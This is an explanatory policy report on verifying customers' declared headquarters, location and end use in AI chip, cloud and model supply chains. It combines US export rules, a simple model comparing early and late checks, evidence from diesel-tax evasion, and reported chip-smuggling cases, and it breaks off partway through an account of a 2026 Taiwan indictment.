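# Where and when to verify customers in AI chip, cloud and model supply chains

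## The supply chain and what customers declare

Export law bars suppliers of AI chips, rented computing power and AI models from selling to some customers, and suppliers' own terms bar others. Whether a customer is permitted often depends on facts that the customer knows far better than the supplier, such as where its parent company has its headquarters, where the goods will end up and what it plans to do with them. The customer states these facts, called its declared status, on an order form or in a contract, and the supplier decides whether to go ahead. A checkpoint is any point in the supply chain where someone tests a declared status, before or after supply.

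Few suppliers deal with the final user, which makes the testing harder. Intermediaries such as resellers, data centres and cloud providers stand between them, and each may know only the company it buys from and the company it sells to. Diversion means passing goods or access to someone other than the declared user.

### US export rules in outline

The most detailed rules on AI chips come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce. BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, so a chip stays under US rules after its first sale. Whether a seller needs a licence from BIS generally depends on the item, the country of destination, the end user and the end use, according to *Managing Export Control Risks in the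 AI Chip Ecosystem*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The seller knows the item from its own records but relies largely on the customer for information about the other three.

Governments care who uses advanced chips because the computing power that trains a commercial AI model can also train models for military and intelligence work. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation as examples. Governments also want to stay ahead of rivals. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) refers to the need to maintain US "technological superiority".

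BIS's Country Group D:5 contains the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, by the count in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). For export purposes China includes Hong Kong, and the chip rules usually name Macau alongside the group. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to export advanced chips to any company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country, even if the company itself operates elsewhere. BIS confirmed this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group counts as a restricted-country company whatever address appears on its order.

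Suppliers use know-your-customer (KYC) checks, borrowed from banking, to identify a customer, its owners and its purpose. BIS has begun to write these checks into licensing. Since January 2026 it has reviewed applications to export certain chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming denial. The exporter must certify, among other things, that the final recipient will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. It must also list remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent is. The exporter therefore vouches for checks that another company will make on users the exporter may never deal with.

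### Measuring the chip

Sellers and officials can test a chip's power more directly than they can test a customer. US rules measure it as total processing performance (TPP), which BIS defines in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiplying two numbers and adding a third), in trillions per second. The industry counts each of these as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS may be the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers give faster but less precise arithmetic. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts. For chips that handle both dense and sparse matrices, only the dense speed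 counts, which leaves out any gain from skipping zeros.

The table below uses NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, now in full production, as an example. The speeds are NVIDIA's own dense figures, and the last column applies the formula to them.

| Number format | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4 | 35,000 | 4 | 140,000 |
| FP8 | 17,500 | 8 | 140,000 |
| FP16 | 4,000 | 16 | 64,000 |
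| FP32 | 130 | 32 | 4,160 |

Rubin's TPP is therefore 140,000. NVIDIA also advertises 50,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, which would give a TPP of 200,000, but that figure assumes sparsity. NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet marks the specifications as preliminary, so the result could change slightly.

A chip enters the strictest US category at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 if its performance per square millimetre is high enough. Rubin's TPP is 29 times the higher threshold. BIS reviews exports to China case by case for chips below a TPP of 21,000 and a set limit on memory bandwidth. The older H200, at 15,832, is under the TPP limit.

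Aggregate TPP is the total TPP of a group of chips. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has about 10.1 million. The remote access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, applies when a data centre gives restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, which takes at least 86 Rubin GPUs or 758 H200s. NVIDIA is helping to build a site in Japan with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, where a single restricted-country tenant could exceed the threshold with about 0.3 per cent of the GPUs.

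An independent US laboratory must confirm the declared performance of chips covered by the January 2026 policy before they are exported, and it may do so by testing a sample of each batch. There is no comparable test for who owns a customer or what it intends to do with the chips.

### From designer to data centre

Most AI chip designers own no factories. They send their designs to a foundry, a contract manufacturer that makes the silicon dies, so the designer is the foundry's customer. The foundry has the design file and knows the manufacturing process and die size. From these it can estimate the number of transistors, which BIS accepts in some cases as a rough guide to performance. It knows much less about the company behind the design. A small design firm may be working for somebody else, and the foundry initially relies on what the firm says about its headquarters and parent company.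 This matters because a restricted-country company that cannot buy advanced chips might design its own and order them from a foundry abroad. National Law Review lists this as one of three routes to computing power that BIS's latest rule is meant to close.

A packager, known in the trade as an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test) firm, then mounts the dies, often together with memory, and tests the finished chip. The packager can see how many dies go into a package and whether the package contains high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that data-centre AI chips rely on. Its customer is usually the designer or the foundry, so it usually has no direct dealings with the eventual user, and the chip may not have a buyer yet.

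After packaging, the designer sells the chips to server makers such as Dell and Lenovo, which build them into machines. The Economist, in *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*, described NVIDIA as "several steps removed from the end user" in a year when the company expected to sell more than 6 million AI chips. The server maker is closer to the end user and sees a purchaser, a delivery address and, when it asks, an end user's name. But that name is also a declaration. The Wire China recounts an order in which the buyer falsely told Lenovo that the end user was an AI company in Thailand. Lenovo had already released the chips when BIS agents detained them in February 2025, as the buyer tried to export them through Atlanta.

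Many servers pass through a distributor or reseller, which sells to companies that the server maker never deals with. A reseller can look at a buyer's company papers, line of business and paying account, which sometimes don't fit the order. Morrison Foerster describes charges over the use of a Florida company, Janford Realtor, which had no legitimate role in the chip industry and allegedly ordered AI chips under fake contracts naming end users in Malaysia and Thailand. In another case, prosecutors allege that a California company listed freight forwarders as the final recipients of its chips and took payment from firms that received none of the goods. The Economist mentions a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai that exported $322 million of technology to Russia in 2024, much of it Dell servers with NVIDIA chips. The US later sanctioned the company.

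Whoever handles a sale can see warning signs like these much more easily than a chip designer two or three sales away. The incentive to ignore them is strong, because banned chips sell through intermediaries at a markup of 30 to 50 per cent, according to an industry executive who spoke to The Economist. Some evidence also comes from outside any single sale. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to identify three pathways by which restricted NVIDIA chips probably reach Chinese users. In one, universities and research institutions acquire the chips directly.

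The data centre operator is normally the last company to take physical delivery of the chips, so the seller has a site it can check. Morrison Foerster advises suppliers to confirm that the site has enough power, cooling and floor space for the chips ordered, and notes that BIS treats a shortfall as a sign of possible diversion. However, a genuine data centre can pass this check without the supplier learning anything about its tenants.

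### From cloud tenant to the model's users

Remote access generally means using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS used to advise that this service fell outside the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user. A cloud provider can ordinarily see who holds the account, how they pay, which network addresses the tenant connects from and how much computing power it uses. It usually can't see what the tenant is computing without looking into the tenant's private work. The tenant may also not be the real user, since it can rent out the capacity to others. The remote access rule therefore covers indirect as well as direct access, including access through an intermediary, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced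 Computing* (2026) points out.

Some tenants are model developers, which use the rented chips to train AI models and supply them to others. The data centre can see that a training run puts a large, steady load on many chips, but it cannot tell from the load who will receive the finished model. The recipient can matter legally. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that the remote access rule also covers training models for D:5 companies. The data centre therefore has to rely on the developer's account of its future customers, some of whom the developer may not have found yet.

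Developers often sell access to their models through an API (application programming interface), which lets another company's software send requests to a model and receive its answers. The developer sees the API customer's account and payment details and can also see the requests, which is more than a cloud provider usually sees of its tenants' work. However, the API customer may run its own product, such as a tutoring app or a customer-service chatbot, whose users reach the model through the API customer's account. The developer receives what these users write without necessarily learning their names or countries. Only the API customer is in a position to ask, and it may have no commercial reason to do so. If a developer instead publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) for anyone to download, there may be no customer account to examine.

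### The kinds of declared status

*Headquarters and ultimate parent.* The location of a buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent decides many chip cases, but it is hard to check because ownership can have several layers. The company that signs the order may belong to a holding company in a second country, which belongs to a fund in a third. A company register may show only the nearest owner, and some registers are closed to the public. Owners also change after a sale. BIS expects data centres' KYC checks to cover direct and indirect ownership or control, so that companies cannot escape the remote access rule through restructurings or spin-offs. A buyer may gain as much from claiming an American parent as from hiding a Chinese one. Sellers now need a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion,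 unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the seller meets certain reporting requirements.

*Location.* A delivery record shows where a crate arrived, but the servers can be moved afterwards. If the named recipient is a freight forwarder, the declared destination may itself be only a stop on the way. For remote users, the supplier has to infer location from a billing address or a network connection, neither of which proves where the person is.

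*End use.* At the time of sale, the customer's use of the chips is only a plan and cannot be inspected. A data centre may buy chips to serve local customers and take on different customers a year later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the remote access rule applies to such a change even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original export. Sometimes the kind of computation matters. For example, the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. A company from a restricted country could rent chips for that purpose and later use them to train a general-purpose model, without buying anything new or moving any hardware.

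*Personal identity.* Governments and suppliers also need to know which people and organisations they are dealing with, partly because some are on lists such as BIS's Entity List, which names foreign parties subject to special licence requirements. Screening works only if the name being checked is the right one. An identity document can show that a person exists and resembles the photograph, but it can't show that this person will be the one using the chips or the model, rather than an employer, a client or a friend who has the password.

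## Comparing early and late checks

An early check happens before the customer receives the chips, computing time or model, and a late check happens while the customer holds the chips or uses the service. Which works better depends on how many parties need checking, what the checker can observe, whether mistakes are reversible, and how easily goods or access can bypass the checkpoint.

### What differs between checkpoints

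The number of parties usually grows along the chain. A foundry that makes advanced chips sells to relatively few designers, while a large cloud provider may have thousands of tenants. Much of the cost of a check is fixed, since tracing the owners of a small company can take as long as tracing those of a large one. Checking a few big customers therefore costs less per chip than checking many small ones, and a government can supervise a few checkers more closely than many. In January 2025, BIS added due diligence procedures for foundries and packagers, a stage of the chain with few parties.

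Companies early in the supply chain know the product well but know little about who will use it. Only a late check can catch a declaration that becomes false after the early check, such as when a data centre changes its customers after delivery.

A supplier that discovers a false declaration before shipping keeps the goods. After delivery, someone has to find the servers, possibly in a country whose government has little reason to help, and then persuade or compel the holder to give them up. A provider that rents out computing power still has the chips and can close the account the same day, but the customer keeps whatever it has already computed, including any model it has finished training and copied elsewhere.

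Customers can bypass a checkpoint without forging documents. National Law Review reports that as BIS tightened controls on sales to China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips. Companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. Even a perfect check on every chip buyer would not have stopped a company that only rented. Some of the chips were probably also diverted into China, so the import figures alone don't show how much of the increase came from rental and how much from diversion.

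### A small model

Suppose that N buyers place orders. F of them are false, meaning that their declared status is untrue, and the other G are genuine. Four quantities describe a check:

- the detection rate, d, is the share of false buyers that the check catches;
- the false-alarm rate, a, is the share of genuine buyers that it wrongly stops;
- the cost, c, is what it takes to check one buyer;
- the recoverable share, r, is the part of the harm that someone can still prevent after catching a false buyer. It is 1 if nothing has left the warehouse and lower after delivery.

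The results are then:

diversions prevented = F × d × r

genuine buyers stopped = G × a

If H is the harm done by one diversion and L is the loss from stopping one genuine buyer, the check is worth making when

F × d × r × H > G × a × L + N × c.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 buyers are false. All the rates in this example are assumptions for illustration. An early check that catches 50 per cent of false buyers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine ones stops 10 false buyers and 49 genuine ones. About five in six of the buyers it stops are therefore genuine, because genuine buyers outnumber false ones by 49 to 1.

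With these numbers, the early check is worth making if 10H is greater than 49L + 1,000c, which means the harm from one diversion must exceed the loss of about five genuine sales plus the cost of 100 checks. A government that fears a diverted cluster will be used to train military models may find this condition easy to meet. A distributor may not, because it pays for the checks and loses the sales, while most of the harm falls on others.

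Suppose a late check catches 16 of the 20 false buyers, or 80 per cent, because by then there is a site to visit and a pattern of use to examine. If the authorities can recover only a quarter of what those 16 received, the check prevents the equivalent of 4 diversions, fewer than the weaker early check prevents.

The same late check works much better for rented computing power. Suppose each false tenant has a one-year contract and uses the chips at a steady rate, and the provider catches it after three months. The provider can still cut off the other nine months of computing, so the recoverable share is 75 per cent.

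| | Early check | Late check, delivered chips | Late check, rented compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| False buyers found, out of 20 | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Recoverable share | 100% | 25% | 75% |
| Diversions prevented (equivalent) | 10 | 4 | 12 |
| Checks made per diversion prevented | 100 | 250 | 83 |

The late check does better than the early one when the recoverable share exceeds 62.5 per cent, which is the early detection rate divided by the late one. To reach that share, the provider would have to catch the one-year tenant within four and a half months, assuming steady use. That assumption favours the late check. A tenant that needs the chips only for a single ten-week training run will have finished before the provider acts in month three, so closing its account then recovers almost nothing of value.

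Bypass lowers the figures further. If 10 of the 20 false buyers rent computing power instead of buying chips, a check on chip sales does not cover them and catches only 5. Tightening that check may make things worse by giving more false buyers a reason to rent. A supplier or government therefore has to consider the detection rate across all the routes a false buyer could take, which may be far below the rate at any one checkpoint.

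According to WilmerHale, the remote access rule places obligations on both the companies that supply the hardware and those that hold it after export, including data centre operators outside the United States. National Law Review advises suppliers to consider whether their procedures continue after shipment and can detect a change in a data centre's use.

### Two checks on the same document

Using both checks should catch more false buyers than either one alone, but how many more depends on whether they fail for the same reasons. In the example, the early check misses 10 of the 20 false buyers. If the late check is independent, meaning that its chance of catching a false buyer is the same whether or not the early check caught that buyer, it catches 80 per cent of those 10, and two get past both checks.

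Suppose instead that both checkers rely on the same company register, and the late checker reads it more carefully. The late check then finds everyone the early check would have found, plus six more. Four false buyers get past both checks, the same number that would get past the late check alone. The early check is still useful because it stops 10 false buyers before they receive anything. If each check caught 50 per cent, two independent checks would miss 5 false buyers, while two fully overlapping checks would miss 10, the same number as one check alone.

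Partial overlap gives a result in between, and some pairs of checks catch more buyers than independent checks would. If the four buyers that fool the late check are all among the ten that the early check catches, none get through. A supplier can aim for this by choosing a second check that catches the buyers the first tends to miss. For example, somebody with convincing company papers may have no building with enough electricity for the servers, and somebody with a real data centre may have a hidden parent company.

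Much of the checking along the chip supply chain overlaps. A reseller may pass a buyer's false end-user name to a distributor, which passes it to the server maker. If all three screen that name against the Entity List, they repeat the same check. The remote access rule carries a similar risk. To show that it had no knowledge of a prohibited use, an exporter needs records of the data centre's KYC checks. According to National Law Review, if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter faces a red flag, a warning sign that it must resolve before going ahead. This catches data centres that keep poor records, but an exporter that receives a complete file containing a tenant's false ownership chart will probably believe the chart, as the data centre did.

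Checks that examine different facts may not back each other up. The January 2026 licensing policy in the Federal Register combines a laboratory test before export with KYC screening of remote users by the recipient. The two checks are independent, but the laboratory test measures the chip, so it can't catch a user whom the recipient admitted on false information. A second check backs up the first only if it tests the same declared status using different evidence.

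### Checking only some claims

Thorough checks on everybody are expensive, and economists have studied when a checker can do without them. The standard model comes from Townsend (1979), *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification*. In it, people with uncertain incomes would all gain by insuring one another, but only each person knows their own income unless somebody pays to verify it. They agree in advance when to verify incomes. The model offers one explanation for why so many loans are simple debt.

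For example, suppose a lender funds a firm whose profits only the firm can see, and the contract requires a repayment of 60. If the firm pays 60, the lender doesn't check anything. If the firm reports that it can't pay, the lender pays for an audit and takes whatever the firm has. All unaudited reports must require the same repayment, since otherwise every firm would choose the report with the lowest repayment. The lender therefore needs to audit only the reports that would reduce what it receives. If an audit costs 5 and one firm in five falls short, audits cost an average of 1 per loan, compared with 5 if the lender audits every firm.

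Suppliers should focus their checks on claims that bring the customer an advantage. For instance, a buyer in Malaysia could avoid a licence requirement by claiming a US parent, so its claim deserves more attention than the same claim from a buyer in Ohio with a long trading history. A tenant that rents a few chips has little to gain under the remote access rule by hiding its parent, because a small amount of computing power doesn't bring the data centre near the threshold, though the provider does have to add up what related tenants use.

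The saving is smaller than in lending, however. In the loan example, most firms report that they can pay, and the lender can believe them because that report costs them money. Almost every chip buyer claims to have no restricted parent, because a company that admitted to having one would not expect to get the chips without a licence. The claim therefore does little to separate false buyers from genuine ones, and suppliers need other information, such as the order's size or the company's age.

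A supplier can use a cheap check on everybody and a thorough check on those it flags. In the worked example, that would mean 59 thorough checks instead of 1,000. If the thorough check were perfect, the 49 genuine buyers who had been flagged would all get their chips after a delay. The 10 false buyers that passed the cheap check would also get theirs, since nobody would look at them again. The second stage therefore corrects false alarms but leaves the detection rate at 50 per cent, unless the supplier also examines some unflagged buyers at random.

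*Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (2024) considers an allocator that has several identical objects to give away, can check only a fixed number of applicants, and cannot charge them. The allocator's best rule gives some objects on merit to applicants with high claims and distributes others by lottery. The lottery guarantees ordinary applicants some chance, which weakens their reason to exaggerate. The rule suits cases where a poor allocation wastes an object but does no further damage, so it fits restricted chips badly, because a false buyer could win them in the lottery.

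*Optimal Sequential Assignment with Capacity Constrained Verification* (2026) studies positions that must be filled one after another. When the positions outnumber the remaining checks, checking the current candidate against a threshold gives the same expected payoff as filling the position unchecked. The allocator will have to fill some positions without a check anyway, so it makes no difference whether it uses a check now or saves it. Unlike this allocator, a chip supplier can leave an order unfilled until it has time to check the buyer, and much of the value of an early check comes from this ability to wait.

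### Evidence from diesel taxes

There is little direct measurement of how well early and late checks work on AI chips. American diesel taxes are a useful comparison because they also depend on a declared status. Truck diesel and home heating oil are chemically almost the same, but only fuel for road use is taxed. Anyone who declared that fuel was for heating and then sold it to truckers could keep the unpaid tax, about 32 to 60 cents a gallon in state and federal tax at 2013 rates.

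The fuel passes from prime suppliers, which store it at large terminals, to regional distributors and then to retail stations. States have collected their tax at different stages, and Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues (2016), in *Does Tax-Collection Invariance Hold?*, used these differences to test whether it matters who pays the tax authority. Simple economic theory predicts that it doesn't, because prices adjust until the burden falls on the same people. They found that when states collected from wholesalers instead of retailers, tax revenue rose and drivers paid more of the tax, probably because retailers had found it easier to evade.

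The working-paper version, *Do the Laws of Tax Incidence Hold?* (Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues, 2013), records 29 changes in the collection point between 1986 and 2006. In 28 of them the state moved collection up the chain: eight from retailers to distributors, five from retailers to prime suppliers, and fifteen from distributors to prime suppliers. Only New Jersey moved it down. The researchers compared the year-to-year change in taxed gallons in states that changed their system with the change in states that did not.

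Taxed gallons rose by 6.7 per cent when a state moved collection from retailers to distributors, and by 8.2 per cent when it moved collection from retailers to prime suppliers. The increase came in the year of the change. Moving collection from distributors to prime suppliers had no clear effect. A simpler comparison of averages, adjusted for differences between states and years, suggests a smaller gain, because states that collected from retailers started out only about 3 per cent behind those that collected from distributors.

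A 10-cent tax also raised the retail price by about 2 cents more in states that collected from prime suppliers than in states that collected from retailers. The increase showed up first in the wholesale price, and once the researchers controlled for that, the collection point had no separate effect on the retail price. This fits the evasion explanation, in which stations that evaded the tax had passed some of the saving on to drivers, and the discount shrank when evasion became harder.

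The study also explains why neither end of the chain is the best place to stop every kind of false statement. Prime suppliers are few (the Internal Revenue Service counted 1,343 active terminals) and easy to monitor, but they are far from the final use and can plausibly report that road fuel is for heating or is going to another state. Fuel at a retail station is almost certainly for road use in that state, so both lies are harder to tell there, but stations are too numerous to watch closely. Distributors are in the middle, and some schemes passed fuel through a series of paper companies until the one that owed the tax disappeared. When states stopped collecting from retailers, ease of monitoring mattered more than closeness to the user. Above the distributor, a poorer view of the fuel's use may have offset the gain from dealing with fewer firms, though the data can't confirm this.

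In the paper's economic model, tax evasion is profitable, so a higher tax attracts firms that are good at evading, and the resulting fall in prices pushes out some that are not. The share of false firms therefore depends on where the check takes place. If evasion is easy at a stage where anyone can set up a company, that stage will fill with evaders. Prime suppliers need sites and permits, which makes entry harder. Chip resellers are probably closer to fuel distributors, and the markup on banned chips corresponds to the unpaid tax. If a government relies on a weak check at the reseller stage, the 20 false buyers in the example of 1,000 may soon become 50.

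States did not choose their collection points at random. Kopczuk and colleagues looked for differences in income, politics and other characteristics that might explain both the choice and the revenue, and found few. They could not rule out unmeasured causes, such as a state tightening its audits in the same year it changed its collection point.

The other study concerns a mark on the product. From October 1993, federal rules required distributors to add red dye to untaxed diesel. An inspector who found red fuel in a truck's tank had evidence that the owner had not paid the tax, without tracing invoices. Marion and Muehlegger (2008), in *Measuring Illegal Activity and the Effects of Regulatory Innovation*, found that diesel sales rose by 26 per cent after the rules took effect, while sales of untaxed heating oil fell by a similar amount. Real demand for trucking and heating could hardly have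 shifted that far at once, so most of the shift was probably fuel that buyers had previously declared falsely.

Several other patterns support that reading. Sales responded more in states with higher taxes, where evasion had paid better, and in states where audits were likely to be more expensive. Before dyeing began, heating oil sales also varied less with the weather than they would have if people had used all of it to heat buildings. Taxed sales jumped in the month dyeing began, before the federal government moved its own collection point up to prime suppliers in 1994.

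Dyeing combined the advantages of early and late checks. Staff applied the mark at a limited number of terminals, and inspectors could read it anywhere further down the chain. Inspectors also no longer had to rely on the seller's paperwork alone, so sellers could not get past every check with a false invoice. The benefit partly faded, and Marion and Muehlegger found signs in later prices and sales that evaders had developed new methods.

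### How far the diesel evidence applies to chips

The case for checking at a stage with few firms carries over fairly well from fuel to AI chips, at least for facts those firms can see. A foundry can count the dies it makes for each designer, much as a terminal can measure the fuel it pumps. But a foundry or chip designer, like a terminal operator, has to rely on what others say about what happens several sales later. A data centre or cloud provider is better placed to know that.

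Unpaid tax is much easier to recover than chips. A state that discovers unpaid fuel tax can demand the amount with interest and a penalty, and if the firm still exists the state may end up no worse off. The diesel studies therefore measure how much evasion a collection point prevents or detects, and provide little information about the share that can be recovered. They also can't show what a wrongly stopped buyer loses. Some states tax the fuel first and refund users who later show that they used it for an exempt purpose, but a refund from a chip supplier wouldn't make up for the six months a genuine buyer spent waiting for servers.

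Diesel evasion was also widespread. If the 26 per cent jump came mostly from false declarations, perhaps a fifth of the fuel used on the road had gone untaxed. A check with modest accuracy works well when false buyers are that common. If 200 of 1,000 buyers were false, the early check in the worked example would stop 100 false buyers and 40 genuine ones. If only 20 were false, it would stop 10 false buyers and 49 genuine ones. Fuel-tax results are therefore a poor guide to how many genuine chip buyers a similar check would inconvenience for each false one it stops, unless false buyers are far more common than the example assumes.

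The red dye has no exact counterpart for chips. Dye marks the permitted use of a fuel that burns once, whereas a chip lasts for years and may serve many users, not all of them permitted. A check on a chip's location comes closest, since it also reads evidence from the product itself, but it cannot identify a tenant using the chip from another country. Rented computing power needs no such mark, because the provider keeps the hardware and can recheck the tenant's status at any time.

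Researchers could measure diesel evasion because the government recorded sales of both taxed and untaxed fuel, and a false declaration shifted gallons from the taxed total to the untaxed one. For chip exports, investigators can use trade records to identify probable diversion routes, as C4ADS did, but no official data series separates chips with true declarations from those with false ones. Without such data, researchers cannot yet estimate a detection rate for any checkpoint in the chip supply chain as they did for diesel.

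## What a customer's own statement is worth

The cheapest way to test a declared status is to ask the customer for a signed statement of it. Under self-certification, the supplier accepts that statement without independent proof. Most other checks also start from the statement, because an inspector needs a claim to compare with what is on the site.

### What the customer signs

In the chip trade the signed statement is usually called an end-user certificate. Someone with authority at the buying company signs it before the seller ships. BIS described what it should contain in BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which it issued on 13 May 2025. The list is advice, and BIS does not ask sellers to replace forms that already work. The customer should state:

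- its name, address, line of business and website, and whether it is the purchaser, a consignee or the end user;
- what it will do with the goods, such as use them, hold them in stock, resell them to a named buyer or rent out their computing power;
- the end user's name and address, and the addresses for delivery and installation;
- where it and the end user have their headquarters or ultimate parents.

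A customer that rents out computing power should also attest that it is not letting restricted-country companies use the chips to train AI models. Every customer should promise to comply with the EAR and to impose the same conditions on its own buyers. The signer adds a job title, contact details and the date.

The seller then looks for gaps and contradictions, such as BIS's example of a telephone number that does not match the country where the customer is supposed to be. BIS also advises sellers to ask new customers for a copy of their business licence and to treat unwillingness to attest as a possible red flag. If the customer is a reseller, the seller may have the reseller's promise but nothing signed by the final user.

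### The red flags of May 2025

BIS listed 11 red flags specific to advanced chips, in addition to its general know-your-customer guidance. The table groups them by the evidence a seller would use.

| Evidence | Red flags |
|---|---|
| Purchase history | The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when US controls began; or it did, and its purchases have risen significantly since |
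| Company and address | A home address with an order too large for personal use; little online presence, or suspicious differences between the English and other versions of a website; a consignee whose business doesn't need many chips; an address shared with, or similar to, that of a party on a US restricted list; an end user whose address is a law firm, virtual office or shipping company |
| Destination | A purchaser in a country for which the seller needs a licence |
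| Missing answers | An unknown installation address or parent company; a data centre that does not or cannot affirm that it has the power, cooling and space; a cloud provider that does not or cannot affirm that its users have no headquarters in China |

A seller can learn little from the purchase-history flags alone, because many genuine buyers will trigger them. An AI company founded in 2023 automatically triggers the first, and an older one that expanded during the AI boom probably triggers the second.

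The missing-answer flags have the opposite weakness, because a customer can avoid them by giving a false answer. A genuine start-up that orders servers before its building is finished cannot truthfully say it has the power to run them, so it is flagged while a liar is not. NVIDIA has objected to treating such buyers as suspects. When asked about buyers that allegedly lacked data-centre space, it called a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country an opportunity for America, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*. This is a fair point about start-ups, but it doesn't explain why a seller should ship before the space exists. A dated lease and a power contract would let the seller approve the order and hold delivery until the site is ready.

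To guard against false statements by customers, BIS mainly advises sellers to ask the data centre to attest in writing that the end user is authorised to operate there and that the site can run the type of server being exported. The data centre has less to gain from the chips than the buyer does, although it may want the buyer's rent. BIS also recommends, as a best practice, confirming the attestation through a site visit or independent certified auditors. Data centres able to run 10 megawatts or more of such servers merit additional scrutiny. The law firm Miller & Chevalier similarly suggested in *Key Takeaways from BIS Announcements and Guidance* (2025) that its clients verify the data centre's statement independently if possible.

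### How far a seller may rely on the signature

The EAR forbid sellers to proceed with a transaction when they have "knowledge" that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Knowledge includes awareness that a violation is highly probable, which officials can infer when someone consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning them. BIS's guidance therefore warns sellers not to "self-blind". An article on the legal publishing site Mondaq (2025) advises companies to expect enforcement cases based on the "high probability" part of the definition.

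BIS's general know-your-customer guidance lets a seller rely on what a customer says if there are no red flags. Once a red flag appears, the seller has to resolve it, and the customer's signature on a form isn't enough. For example, a certificate naming a data centre as the installation site is weak evidence if the seller's engineer has reported that the site has no spare power. BIS has since gone further for remote access, with a presumption against data centres that withhold information.

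A signed certificate is evidence about a buyer only to the extent that false buyers are less willing than honest ones to sign it. In the example of 1,000 buyers, 20 of them false, the chance that a given buyer is false is 2 per cent before any check. If all 1,000 sign, the chance is still 2 per cent, because the false buyers signed too. If five of the false buyers refuse to sign and drop out, 15 of the remaining 995 are false, and the chance falls to about 1.5 per cent.

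Red flags change the odds much more. If a red flag is as accurate as the early check in that example, about one flagged buyer in six is false. A second, independent flag of the same accuracy raises that chance to about two in three. BIS has not put a number on "high probability", but a seller with two independent red flags in its file would struggle to argue that a signed form had reassured it.

### When lying pays

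A customer that is considering a false statement can compare what it would gain with what it might lose. In its simplest form, lying pays when

B > q × min(P, W),

where B is the gain from obtaining the goods, q is the chance of discovery, P is the penalty and W is everything the liar has to lose. The term min(P, W) means the smaller of the two, since nobody can take more from a company than it has.

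Black-market prices give a rough idea of B. TNW (2026) reported that servers with NVIDIA's B300 chips sell in China for around $1 million each, nearly double the American price. If the seller keeps $300,000 of the difference per server after paying intermediaries and shippers, an order of 50 servers brings a gain of $15 million.

The first example is an established cloud company worth $1 billion. If being caught lying would cost it $200 million in fines, lost contracts and lost access to chips, a lie that gains it $15 million pays only if the chance of discovery is below 7.5 per cent. At 10 per cent, the expected loss is $20 million. The company's signed statement therefore gives some assurance, provided that someone is likely enough to check it.

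A shell company with $500,000 in assets and no real business faces the same $200 million penalty on paper, but it can lose only the $500,000. Lying is therefore profitable even if discovery is certain, and raising the penalty to $400 million would not change that. A seller could ask for a deposit that the buyer forfeits if its statement proves false, but with a 50 per cent chance of discovery the deposit would have to be $29.5 million. The servers would cost about $27 million at American prices, so few genuine buyers could afford the deposit as well.

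Catching such a company before delivery works better because the company then gains nothing. Its owners can still try again under a new name. If each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success, two attempts give them a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The Florida property company mentioned earlier, Janford Realtor, resembles the shell in this calculation. According to World Journal's *走私Nvidia晶片 繞道泰國、馬來西亞再轉運中國 2中國人1華裔被訴* (2025), US prosecutors allege that Chinese buyers paid nearly $4 million for chips and systems, with money moving through the shell company or the supplier's account. A fine on the company would have achieved little once the money had moved on. The four people prosecutors charged stood to lose much more, because a prison sentence does not depend on a company's assets.

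### The Taiwan indictment

In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged eight people over the sale of servers to China, and a ninth over related payments. The sellers had asked for almost everything that BIS recommends. According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), a customer buying Super Micro servers with B300 chips had to be on NVIDIA's whitelist, had to provide documents on the end user and end use, and could not resell the servers. For large orders, staff from both companies also had to inspect the site. The threshold was eight servers, and this order was for 130.

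*高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告* (2026), from the Taiwanese news outlet UDN, gives the most detailed account of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that two executives of Flying Tiger Technology, a server trading firm, planned from the start to resell the machines. They ordered through a distributor, Albatron, which advanced the money, so Super Micro's Taiwan subsidiary did not examine where Flying Tiger's funds came from. A Super Micro sales manager allegedly explained the review procedure to them so they could prepare the right papers.

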